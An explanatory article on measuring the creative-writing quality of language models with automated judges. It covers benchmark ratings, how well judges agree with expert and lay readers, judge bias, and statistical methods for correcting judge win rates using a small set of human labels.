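Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark asks models for short stories built around ten required elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which seven language models graded each story from 0 to 10. In the newer version, automated judges compare two stories written for the same elements and decide which is better and by how much.

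The benchmark's software corrects these margins for the judges' measured bias toward the story labeled A, then fits Thurstone-style ratings. It computes confidence intervals by resampling both the stories and the judges, so the intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of judges.

The April 2026 version rated 23 models using 134 of the 253 possible pairings. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting came first with a rating of 4.04 (interval 3.79 to 4.35), followed by the same model at medium reasoning with 3.63 (3.37 to 3.91) and Claude Opus 4.7 with 3.34 (3.17 to 3.47). Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 prompts, and its rating covers only the stories it wrote.

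The leaderboard also lists Bradley-Terry scores for reference. Ranking by these scores swaps second and third place, and fifth and sixth. Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast fall from 17th and 18th to the bottom, both with a score of −14.9843, while the next-lowest score is −4.7. This looks like separation, probably because the two models lost every comparison that the Bradley-Terry fit counted.

Epoch AI points out that the new ratings are centered on zero across the models in the pool, so a model's rating can change when the pool changes, even if its stories stay the same. Ratings from two releases of the leaderboard are therefore not directly comparable.

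### Checking for non-transitivity

The simplest check is to compare the predicted and observed win rates for every pairing. The regression should include the position effect, since averaging over a strong position effect also stops margins from adding up. In the invented cycle, the regression predicts that A will beat B in 150 of 300 comparisons, but A won 200. The standard error is about 9 wins, so the prediction is off by almost six standard errors. With 12 candidates there are 66 pairings, and about three of the predictions would be off by more than two standard errors by chance alone.

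An evaluator can also add pair effects, like those in the UK AI Security Institute's framework, and check whether they improve predictions on new prompts. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each matchup into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in cycles. For three candidates with equally many comparisons per pair, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. It is 0.69 for the invented cycle, where it accounts for all of the log-odds and the ranking part is zero. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, its absolute value is 0.06, which changes a win rate by about 1.5 percentage points near an even contest.

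If the cyclic part is large, the next step is to fit the candidates' scores separately for each kind of prompt. In the invented example, this removes the cycle and shows that A is the best choice for ghost stories.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose rewording each prompt several times, collecting comparisons for every version, and discarding the versions that produce too many cycles. Like dropping inconsistent pairs, this can make candidates look further apart than they are, because cycles are most common among similar candidates. It is also unclear how reliably fewer cycles indicate a more accurate ranking, because earlier studies reported consistency and accuracy separately (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026).

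If the budget allows only comparisons with a baseline, the evaluator can repeat a sample of them with a second baseline of medium strength, preferably from another model family. Candidates that rank in the same order against both baselines need no further comparison. If two candidates that matter swap ranks, the evaluator should compare them directly, on enough prompts to detect the smallest difference that would affect a decision.

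## Does an automated judge agree with readers about creative quality?

An automated judge can pick the same story in both orders, rank every candidate without a cycle, and still prefer stories that readers like less. Such a judge is consistent, because its verdicts agree with each other, but its validity depends on how closely those verdicts match the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, measured both on the same 30 pairs of stories. One model wrote both stories in a pair from one brief. For one story it received the whole brief at once, and for the other it received the requirements one at a time over several turns. An automated judge and one human reader per pair then decided which story followed the brief better and which was better written:

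| Question | Judge keeps its verdict when the order changes | Judge agrees with the reader | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the brief | 76.7% | 63.3% | 0.54 |
| Creative quality | 83.3% | 40.0% | 0.08 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, such as "slightly better" against "clearly better". The judge was steadier about creative quality than about the brief, but on creative quality it agreed with readers hardly more than chance would produce. (An agreement rate of 40% isn't worse than guessing here, because readers could also declare ties.)

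A sample of 30 pairs is too small to support firm conclusions. The judge agreed with the reader on creative quality in 12 pairs (95% interval 25% to 58%) and on the brief in 19 (46% to 78%). If agreement on the two questions were independent, the seven-pair difference would have a p-value of about 0.12.

With one reader per pair, we also can't tell whose taste was unusual when the judge and the reader disagreed. In a separate part of the study, three readers rated the stories in 50 other pairs on five qualities. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 again means chance agreement), was 0.23 for craft and only 0.04 for originality. No judge can agree closely with all the readers when they agree this little with one another.

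### Reddit votes as the standard

Votes on a website are a cheap source of reader preferences. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories for a shared prompt and other members vote on them. Their test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, which average 550 words. The team filtered the stories and pairs in several steps:

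- They kept stories from 2023 or later, since the judges were less likely to have seen these in training.
- Each story needed at least 10 votes and 50 words, and could have at most 2,048 tokens.
- The two vote totals in a pair had to differ by at least 25%.
- The story with more votes had to be the later of the two, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes.
- They removed pairs until the winner was shorter as often as it was longer. Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the time.

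The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more votes in 73% of pairs, averaged over both presentation orders. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models did so in 70% or 71% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 58%.

Fein and colleagues also trained reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, on 43,827 older pairs of stories from the same forum. One kind gives each story a score, and training with the Bradley-Terry model widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. Another kind reads both stories and picks the winner. The best models of each kind agreed with readers about 78% of the time, although they were far smaller than the leading general-purpose judges.

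Accuracy fell to 72% when reward models of the second kind were trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict. Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative. But the models learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so the drop may instead come from imitating a weaker judge. All the general-purpose judges gave an explanation before choosing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better without one.

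#### What the votes measure

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs to see what kind of story won. Winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while losers tended to feel dry or confusing. Grammatical errors generally did not distinguish winners from losers. A simple statistical model using 32 features of the text predicted 61% of the results. Stories with witty dialogue or detailed inner thoughts were more likely to win, and stories with long passages of world-building were less likely to.

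These are plausible signs of a good short story, but also of one that does well on Reddit. The team acknowledges that votes depend partly on social dynamics, posting time and the author's reputation. In some of the instructions they tried, they explicitly told the judge to predict Reddit votes. They kept the instruction that worked best for each model family, so a score of 73% may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit.

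The best trained model did not generalize well. On five other benchmarks of writing preferences, most of which compare edited drafts of AI text, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the other. In another test, it ranked new stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written for 40 LitBench prompts. When readers compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, they chose the higher-ranked one only 56% of the time. An evaluator who uses such a model to judge AI-written stories would therefore be using it where it has been least accurate.

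### Newer judges and expert preferences

WritingPreferenceBench, from 2025, contains pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese that differ in subjective qualities such as style and emotional effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on a sample of it, with expert preferences as the standard. The published counts imply 263 pairs, each shown in both orders. An inconsistent pair gives the judge one correct verdict and one wrong one, so its accuracy on the consistent pairs can also be worked out:

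| Judge | Same text in both orders | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 84% | 62% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 82% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 79% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 51% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge and one of the least accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave different verdicts on 163 pairs when the order was swapped, but agreed with the experts on 72 of the other 100. Those 100 pairs were probably easier than average, so this doesn't show that it is the better judge. Still, these results show that an evaluator who chose a judge by order consistency alone could choose badly. The standard error is up to three percentage points, so differences of a few points between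 judges mean little.

Giving the judges a list of criteria did not help much. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 53% to 57%, while the others stayed level or fell by up to about a point. Accuracy did not fall as the texts got longer, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives judges the harder task of picking the preferred story out of four. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o picked correctly 66% of the time, Grok 3 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57%. A small model that the team trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75%.

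A score of 66% on four stories corresponds to about 86% on pairs, if the three rejected stories are equally weak and choices among four follow the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model. But the standard is less independent than in the other benchmarks, because the score measures agreement with other language models as well as with readers. Four language models scored the AI-written stories. Where their rankings agreed well enough, their majority vote chose the winner and people then checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models disagreed strongly.

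The scores can't show whether judges are improving, because each benchmark uses different texts and a different standard. All these judges are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Which readers?

Expert writers and lay readers can prefer different passages in the same pair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and examples. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and a majority vote within each group decided that group's verdict.

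The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, and the lay readers did so in 44.0%. The two groups must therefore have disagreed on at least 58 pairs, so a judge that matched the experts every time could match the lay majority on at most 61% of pairs. These AI models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models write. The gap between the groups is more relevant here because both read the same texts.

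Their written reasons suggest where the gap came from. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, particular images and whether the style suited the character. One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences were a well-known feature of his style.

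Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Both groups then preferred the AI passages, the experts in 62% of pairs and the lay readers in 69%. The log-odds of preferring the AI passage rose by 2.1 among the experts, a huge effect, but by only 0.55 among the lay readers, a moderate one. Part of this difference may come from the change in authors and models between the two conditions.

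The reversal also makes it unlikely that the experts simply recognized and favored human work. But the experts were not a neutral standard, because they were young writers living in the United States with similar training, and they had written the human passages themselves, although none judged their own.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such differences reflect real differences in taste and should not be averaged away as noise. They combined five datasets, covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a model to predict preferences from these features, then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features. One of the two resulting groups, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence complexity.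 The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

Readers preferred AI texts 57.6% of the time in a dataset judged by business students, and 2.2% of the time in one judged by critics and professional writers. Much of that gap may come from the texts. The students compared film synopses by a small AI model with ones by average writers, while the experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Because both the texts and the readers differed between the datasets, their effects can't be separated.

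Marco and colleagues recommend "reader-sensitive" evaluation. In practice, the evaluator decides whose preferences matter before choosing a judge, compares the judge's choices with those people's choices, and reports a separate win rate for each group. A company with a story-writing app might want its customers' preferences, while a literary magazine might want its editors'.

### The ceiling that readers' disagreement sets

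Suppose a share q of readers prefers the more popular of two stories. Two readers chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1−q)². The best possible judge always picks the more popular story, so it agrees with a random reader with probability q. If each story is equally likely to be the popular one, the readers' kappa is (2q−1)²:

| Readers who prefer the popular story | Two readers agree | Readers' kappa | Best judge agrees with one reader | Best judge agrees with the majority of five |
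|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 54.5% | 0.09 | 65% | 76% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90% | 99% |

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, kappa was between 0.07 and 0.22 for lay readers and between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts. By this formula, even a perfect judge would agree with a single lay reader on at most 63% to 73% of pairs, and with a single expert on at most roughly 82% to 91%. If the split between readers varies from pair to pair, these limits are lower.

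A judge's rate of agreement with readers is hard to interpret without knowing how often readers from the same group agree with each other. Agreeing with individual lay readers 65% of the time could be close to the best possible result, while the same rate with experts would leave plenty of room for improvement.

An automated judge can agree more closely with the pooled opinion of several readers than with a single reader, because individual tastes partly cancel out. Singh and colleagues compared the average of three readers' ratings with automated scores, mostly from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, and found rank correlations of 0.63 for structure and 0.44 for originality. LitBench's votes pool at least ten people's opinions on every story, so the limit on agreement is probably well above that for a single reader. But the benchmark has no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how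 much of the remaining 22% a better judge could get right.

Readers may share some standards that a written instruction can't fully convey to an automated judge, so disagreement among readers may not explain all of the judge's failures. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model could convey 1,270 judging criteria to another. For 65 of them, many related to the identity or community of the writer or audience, performance leveled off below the target even as the models became more capable. The team found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately well or better on about three quarters of those 37. This evidence is indirect for creative writing, because only a few of the 65 criteria concerned it and conveying a criterion is not the same as judging stories by it.

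### Why system rankings can be better than single verdicts

A judge that is unreliable on single stories can still rank the systems that wrote them fairly well. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) compared language models' ratings of 1,056 short stories with human readers' ratings. On single stories, the best judge had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the readers' average. Averaging the ratings of each system's stories before comparing them raised the correlation to 0.70. Individual readers reached 0.73, although this figure is inflated because the average included each reader's own ratings.

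If ties are ignored, a Kendall correlation of 0.25 means the judge put about 62% of story pairs in the same order as readers did, and 0.70 means it did so for 85% of system pairs. Averaging the scores of a system's stories helps because many errors cancel out, as when the judge underrates one story and overrates another.

The systems in that study also differed greatly in quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same judge gave average scores of 1.5 to stories by an older system called HINT, 2.6 to stories by GPT-2 and 3.4 to stories by people. Stories from one current model at two temperatures would be much closer in quality, so a correlation of 0.70 across these systems is weak evidence that the judge would agree with readers when comparing them.

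Judge errors that don't favor either candidate still shrink the measured gap between them, so more pairs are needed to detect it. Suppose readers prefer candidate A to candidate B in 60% of pairs, and a judge gets 40% of pairs wrong regardless of which candidate readers prefer. Out of 100 pairs, the judge wrongly gives B 24 of A's 60 wins and wrongly gives A 16 of B's 40. A still comes out ahead with 52 wins, but its lead falls from 20 wins to 4. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 pairs, compared with about 190 for 60%.

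### When errors favor one setting

Errors that consistently favor one candidate don't cancel out, however many pairs the judge sees. Take another judge that agrees with readers on 75% of pairs, but whose errors all favor B:

| Who decides | Agreement with readers | A's wins given to B | B's wins given to A | A's final wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | – | – | – | 60 |
| Judge with even errors | 60% | 24 | 16 | 52 |
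| Judge with one-sided errors | 75% | 25 | 0 | 35 |

The judge with the higher agreement rate picks the wrong candidate. A's final total depends on the difference between how often the judge wrongly favors A and how often it wrongly favors B. An evaluator can estimate that difference from a sample of readers' verdicts, but not from the overall agreement rate.

Real judges make one-sided errors too. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges and reward models did much worse when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones. In an experiment comparing a model with human writers, such a judge would tend to favor the model.

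In the main experiment by Singh and colleagues, the automated judge and human readers may have disagreed about originality. Over 960 pairs, the automated scores for structure, craft, genre and characterization were higher when the model received the whole brief at once. Three readers' average ratings on 50 pairs were also higher for the whole brief on all four. For originality, the automated scores were 0.08 points out of five higher when the model received the brief in pieces, while the readers' ratings were 0.19 points higher for the whole brief. The readers' interval ran from −0.01 to 0.38, so they may have had no real preference. But the automated scores' interval excluded zero, and someone who saw only those scores would have reported that giving the brief in pieces makes stories more original.

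An evaluator comparing settings should therefore break down the judge's agreement with readers by which candidate the readers preferred. In the example above, the judge with one-sided errors agrees with readers on all 40 pairs where they preferred B, but on only 35 of the 60 where they preferred A. The scrambled-text check would not reveal this problem, since a judge can detect nonsense and still have preferences that favor one setting.

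### Repetition across stories

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with readers on every pair would miss repetition across stories, because it compares only one story from each candidate at a time. Suppose A writes ten stories for the piano-tuner prompt, and in all ten the tuner finds a wedding ring and returns it to a widow. B writes ten stories with different discoveries and endings. If each of A's stories is slightly better than the B story it is paired with, A wins all ten comparisons, even though someone who read all twenty stories might well prefer B.

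No judge could avoid this, because a win rate depends on how likely a candidate is to produce each text, not on how its texts relate to one another. If a third candidate drew one story from A's usual range for each prompt and gave every user that story, its win rate would on average equal A's, even though its users would never see a second idea for any prompt.

The problem is especially relevant to language models. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite several studies in which AI writing tended to be homogeneous, or in which using AI in creative work made the results less diverse as a group. The problem also matters when tuning settings, because lowering the temperature may remove weak stories and raise the win rate while making the remaining stories more alike. An evaluator who looked only at the win rate would miss this loss of variety.

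Variety needs its own measurement, such as the readers' diversity ratings in the min-p study. An evaluator could also show readers two stories that one candidate wrote for the same prompt and ask whether the plots are essentially the same. If readers say yes for 70% of pairs from one setting and 20% from another, the evaluator should report that difference alongside the win rate. It may not matter to someone who wants a single story, but it probably will to a magazine or an app that serves thousands of readers.

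## Can a small set of human judgements correct the judge's win rate?

If readers also judge some of the pairs, the evaluator can measure the automated judge's errors and adjust its win rate for them. The adjustment comes from medicine, where it corrects estimates of how many people have a disease, using the screening test's known error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges.

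### The basic correction

Let θ be the readers' win rate for candidate A, meaning the share of pairs in which they prefer A's text. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge picks A when readers prefer A, and q₀ the chance that it picks B when readers prefer B. The judge's win rate for A, p, includes correct verdicts for A and mistaken ones:

p = θq₁ + (1−θ)(1−q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

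If the judge sees each pair in both orders, q₁ is the share of its verdicts that go to A on pairs where readers prefer A, and q₀ is the share that go to B on pairs where readers prefer B. The formula stays the same.

In the running example of 100 swapped pairs, the judge gave A a win rate of 58%. Three judges with the same average accuracy would imply very different results:

| q₁ | q₀ | Calculation | Readers' win rate for A |
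|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 52% |
| 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 83% |

The average of q₁ and q₀ is 0.73 in every row, so average accuracy isn't enough to correct a win rate. In the second row, the judge counts many of B's wins as wins for A, and correcting this removes most of A's lead.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that picks at random or always picks A. When J is 0.46, moving one point of accuracy from q₁ to q₀ raises the corrected win rate by 1/0.46, or about 2.2 points.

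The correction also works for the earlier example of a judge whose errors all favored B. That judge gave A a win rate of 35%, while readers gave A 60%. Its q₁ was 35/60 and its q₀ was 1, so the formula returns 0.35/0.583, or 60%.

The corrected rate can be impossible. If q₁ were 0.55 and q₀ were 0.80, for example, it would be 109%. Such a result means the accuracy estimates are too noisy or come from texts unlike those in the experiment.

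### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose readers judge another 100 pairs by the same two candidates, and the judge turns out to be 73% accurate on both sides. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate, adapted to verdicts averaged over two orders, is:

variance of θ = [V + (1−θ)² × V₀/m₀ + θ² × V₁/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

V is the variance of the judge's win rate. V₁ is the variance of the judge's scores on the m₁ labeled pairs where readers prefer A, and V₀ is their variance on the m₀ labeled pairs where readers prefer B.

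The judge's win rate of 58% had a standard error of 3.8 points. Dividing by 0.46 raises the standard error to 8.2 points, and including the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ raises it to 10.7. The 95% interval for the readers' win rate is 46% to 88%.

The 100 labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected win rate. If readers prefer A in 67% of them, the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval is 58% to 77%. The corrected rate would have a standard error of 6.8 points even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy and ignores how many of them favored A.

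Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the human labels alone. With one verdict per pair, equal accuracy on both sides and unlimited verdicts, it does so only if the judge is more than 85.4% accurate and the win rate isn't too lopsided. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

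They also tested the correction on the win rates of six older chatbots, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons to measure GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the bias for every chatbot. The intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Correcting the win rates reduced their bias but did not always improve the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash's raw win rates never ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the human votes, while its corrected rates did in 37% of splits. GPT-4.1's raw rates matched the human order in 86% of splits, but correction lowered this to 46% because noise in the estimated accuracies did more harm than the bias. With human votes on 40% of the comparisons, the corrected rates matched the human order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw rates.

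### Using the labels directly

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. Suppose the judge gives A a 58% win rate on 1,000 pairs that readers haven't labeled. On 100 labeled pairs, the judge gives A 56% and readers give it 65%. The judge understated A's win rate by 9 points on the labeled pairs, so the estimate for all pairs is 58 + 9 = 67%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the readers' own figure and adds a fraction λ of what the judge's extra verdicts suggest:

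θ = 65% + λ × (58% − 56%)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The evaluator picks the λ that minimizes the variance, and this λ is smaller for a worse judge. At the running example's rates, the best λ is 0.64 and the estimate is 66%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the basic method is more precise than the misclassification correction in large samples. When each verdict has two outcomes, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Applying their formulas to the running example, with 100 labeled pairs and 1,000 others, gives:

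| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Misclassification correction | 7.3 points |
| Readers' labels alone | 4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 3.9 points |

The judge provides a modest gain. Even with unlimited verdicts, it makes 100 human labels as informative as about 148 at most. For a 95% margin of error of five points, the evaluator would need about 340 labeled pairs without the judge and at least 230 with it. A judge that was 90% accurate on both sides could make 100 labels as informative as about 270.

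### Why the labels should come from the same candidates

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labeled pairs are a random sample of the pairs in the experiment. Lee and colleagues point out that its estimate becomes biased if readers prefer A more often in the labeled pairs than in the others. The misclassification correction remains valid despite this difference if q₀ and q₁ stay the same. Under that condition, a judge's accuracy could be measured once and reused for every new candidate.

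Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which the correction reversed the order of two models. Two judges marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and each model's true accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates shared by both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49 points). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

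With labels for each model's own answers, PPI++ gave the right winner but estimated the lead at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7). On mathematics questions, the shared correction showed a clear lead of 8.9 points for Qwen, although the models were nearly equal.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a good warning, but the corrected win rate can be wrong even when the difference is small or zero. Suppose an evaluator measures q₁ and q₀ at 0.73 each on other candidates, while the true values for A and B are 0.82 and 0.64. J is 0.46 in both cases, yet the corrected win rate would be 67% when readers prefer A in only 48% of pairs.

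The two accuracies can differ between candidates even if the judge isn't biased toward either one. Suppose A usually writes much better stories than B. When readers prefer A's story, the gap in quality is often wide and the judge picks A's too. When they prefer B's, the gap is usually narrow and the judge often picks the wrong story, so q₁ is higher than q₀. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation for a pattern in its data on stories and summaries. With one instruction, Gemini 1.0 Pro agreed with people on 78% of pairs when they preferred one side and 53% when they preferred the other. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 70% and 65%.

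### Bayesian correction tested on stories

Gao and colleagues built two methods on the misclassification formula. Bayesian win-rate sampling replaces the single values of p, q₀ and q₁ with ranges of plausible values. It draws a value of each at random, computes the corrected win rate, and repeats this 10,000 times for each judge. It then pools the results from all the judges and reports their mean or most common value.

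The other method, a Bayesian version of the 1979 Dawid-Skene model, treats the readers' preference on each pair as unknown and estimates it together with each judge's accuracy. It can work without any labels because it rates judges as more accurate when they usually agree with the others. This assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. On the stories and summaries, the judges were two models with three instructions each, so they probably shared many mistakes.

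The hardest test used labels from other pairs of text generators. The table shows the average error in the win rate, in percentage points, on two story datasets and one of summaries:

| Method | HANNA stories | OpenMEVA stories | SummEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' raw win rate | 7.9 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| Win-rate sampling | 12.9 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Dawid-Skene, labels from other generators | 8.4 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
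| Dawid-Skene, no labels | 12.9 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

Both methods helped with the summaries, but neither improved the results on HANNA, and win-rate sampling made them clearly worse. When readers labeled pairs from the generators being compared, labeling 30% of them was generally enough to beat the raw rate. This is a weak test, because those labels already give a fair estimate of the win rate without any judge. Gao and colleagues used the judges' raw rate as their baseline, so their comparison doesn't show how much the judges added.

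### Learning what a judge's margin means

Sood uses the size of the judge's preference as well as its direction. The evaluator uses the labeled pairs to estimate how often A is better by the trusted standard when the judge favors A by a given margin z. The corrected win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the comparisons. A logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), is one simple way to model them. In Sood's chatbot data, where scores run from 0 to 1, β is 4.26, so a margin of 0.1 for A means a 60% chance that A's answer is better, and a margin of 0.5 means an 89% chance.

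Those data used GPT-5's judgements as the trusted standard rather than human judgements, and Sood didn't check a corrected win rate against a known one. The method is promising for judges that report confidence, but the evidence for it is still limited.

The logistic curve also assumes that a margin for A is as trustworthy as the same margin for B. If we assume the same of plain verdicts that match readers 73% of the time, the running example's win rate falls from 58% to 0.58 × 0.73 + 0.42 × 0.27 = 54%. The misclassification correction raised the same 58% to 67%.

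"73% accurate" means something different in each method. In the first, readers agree with 73% of the judge's verdicts for each candidate. In the second, the judge agrees with 73% of the readers' preferences for each candidate. If readers prefer A in 674 of 1,000 pairs, a judge that is 73% accurate in the second sense picks A in 492 of those 674 pairs and in 88 of the other 326. Readers then agree with 85% of its verdicts for A, but only 57% of its verdicts for B.

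An evaluator who has human labels on the right candidates doesn't need to assume either kind of symmetry. The labels show how often readers agree with the judge when it picks A and when it picks B. Using those two rates, both methods give 67% in this example.

### Modeling why judges and readers differ

Bridge, a framework from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, explains the gap between judges and readers using measured features of the texts. It assumes that the judge's preference is a rescaled version of the readers' preference plus an extra taste for certain features:

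judge's log-odds = β × readers' log-odds + γ × feature

When the judge has only two possible verdicts, the evaluator gets its log-odds from the probability it assigns to each answer, or from repeated verdicts, and then fits a logistic regression to the readers' labels. If ties are allowed, the model needs an extra threshold. Suppose A's story is 100 words longer than B's, the judge's log-odds for A's story are 1.0, β is 1.25, and γ is 0.5 per 100 extra words. The readers' log-odds are then (1.0 − 0.5)/1.25 = 0.4, so the judge's 73% preference for A becomes a 60% chance that a reader prefers it.

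Unlike ordinary length control, Bridge removes only the part of the judge's length preference that readers don't share. It also tests whether γ is zero for each feature, so an evaluator can see on which features the judge and readers differ.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings from BigGen Bench. Bridge improved accuracy and made the predicted probabilities more realistic, and rescaling the judge's log-odds helped even without features. However, Bridge can correct only for features that someone has measured. When comparing two settings, adding a column that records which one produced each text would be a sensible way to catch errors that favor one setting.

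A few labels can also show whether to correct for length or style. Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't separate a text's quality from a judge's preference for its fixed features. They also found that the usual correction helps only when quality and the feature are not too closely related. In their simulations, it became harmful above a correlation of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. They therefore apply the correction only if it improves agreement with a small set of trusted labels. With at least ten labels, this rule led to no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, although a failure rate of up to 6% is still consistent with their data.

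Another solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, which directly reveals its preference for length. This is easier with factual answers than with stories, because padding can ruin a story's pace.

### Weighing many judges against a few readers

DIAL has a second stage that uses readers' labels to rank many candidates. After removing each judge's position effect, Cai and colleagues combine the judges' scores into a consensus. In the simplest version, they assume that the readers' scores are proportional to this consensus, so they only have to estimate one number from the labels, the constant of proportionality. With 20 candidates, a regression on the labels alone would have to estimate 19 independent differences.

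The price is that readers can stretch, shrink or reverse the consensus, but can't swap two candidates in the middle of it. The adaptive version lets the labels change the consensus too. It minimizes:

prediction error on readers' verdicts + λ × prediction error on judges' verdicts

This λ is unrelated to the one in PPI++. A large λ keeps the result close to the judges', and a λ of 0 uses only the readers' verdicts. DIAL picks the λ with which the model should best predict each reader's verdict from all the other verdicts, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model for each prediction.

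The team tested this with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of chatbot comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, which had 20 candidates, DIAL's rankings agreed well with rankings from held-out human votes, even when there were too few human labels for a regression on those labels alone to give finite scores. With only 2,000 verdicts from the judges, the adaptive version improved as human labels were added, but the version tied to the judges' consensus hardly improved.

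DIAL is less useful for comparing two settings. Two candidates have only one score difference, so assuming that it is proportional to the consensus still leaves one number to estimate from the readers' labels, the same as without the assumption. By Cai and colleagues' formula, DIAL then saves no labels.

### Whose preference the corrected rate describes

All these methods need a target label for each pair, but readers of stories often disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that an agreed rule decides the label, while Gao and colleagues assume that an "average human expert" exists. In practice, the corrected win rate estimates the average preference of the readers who supplied the labels.

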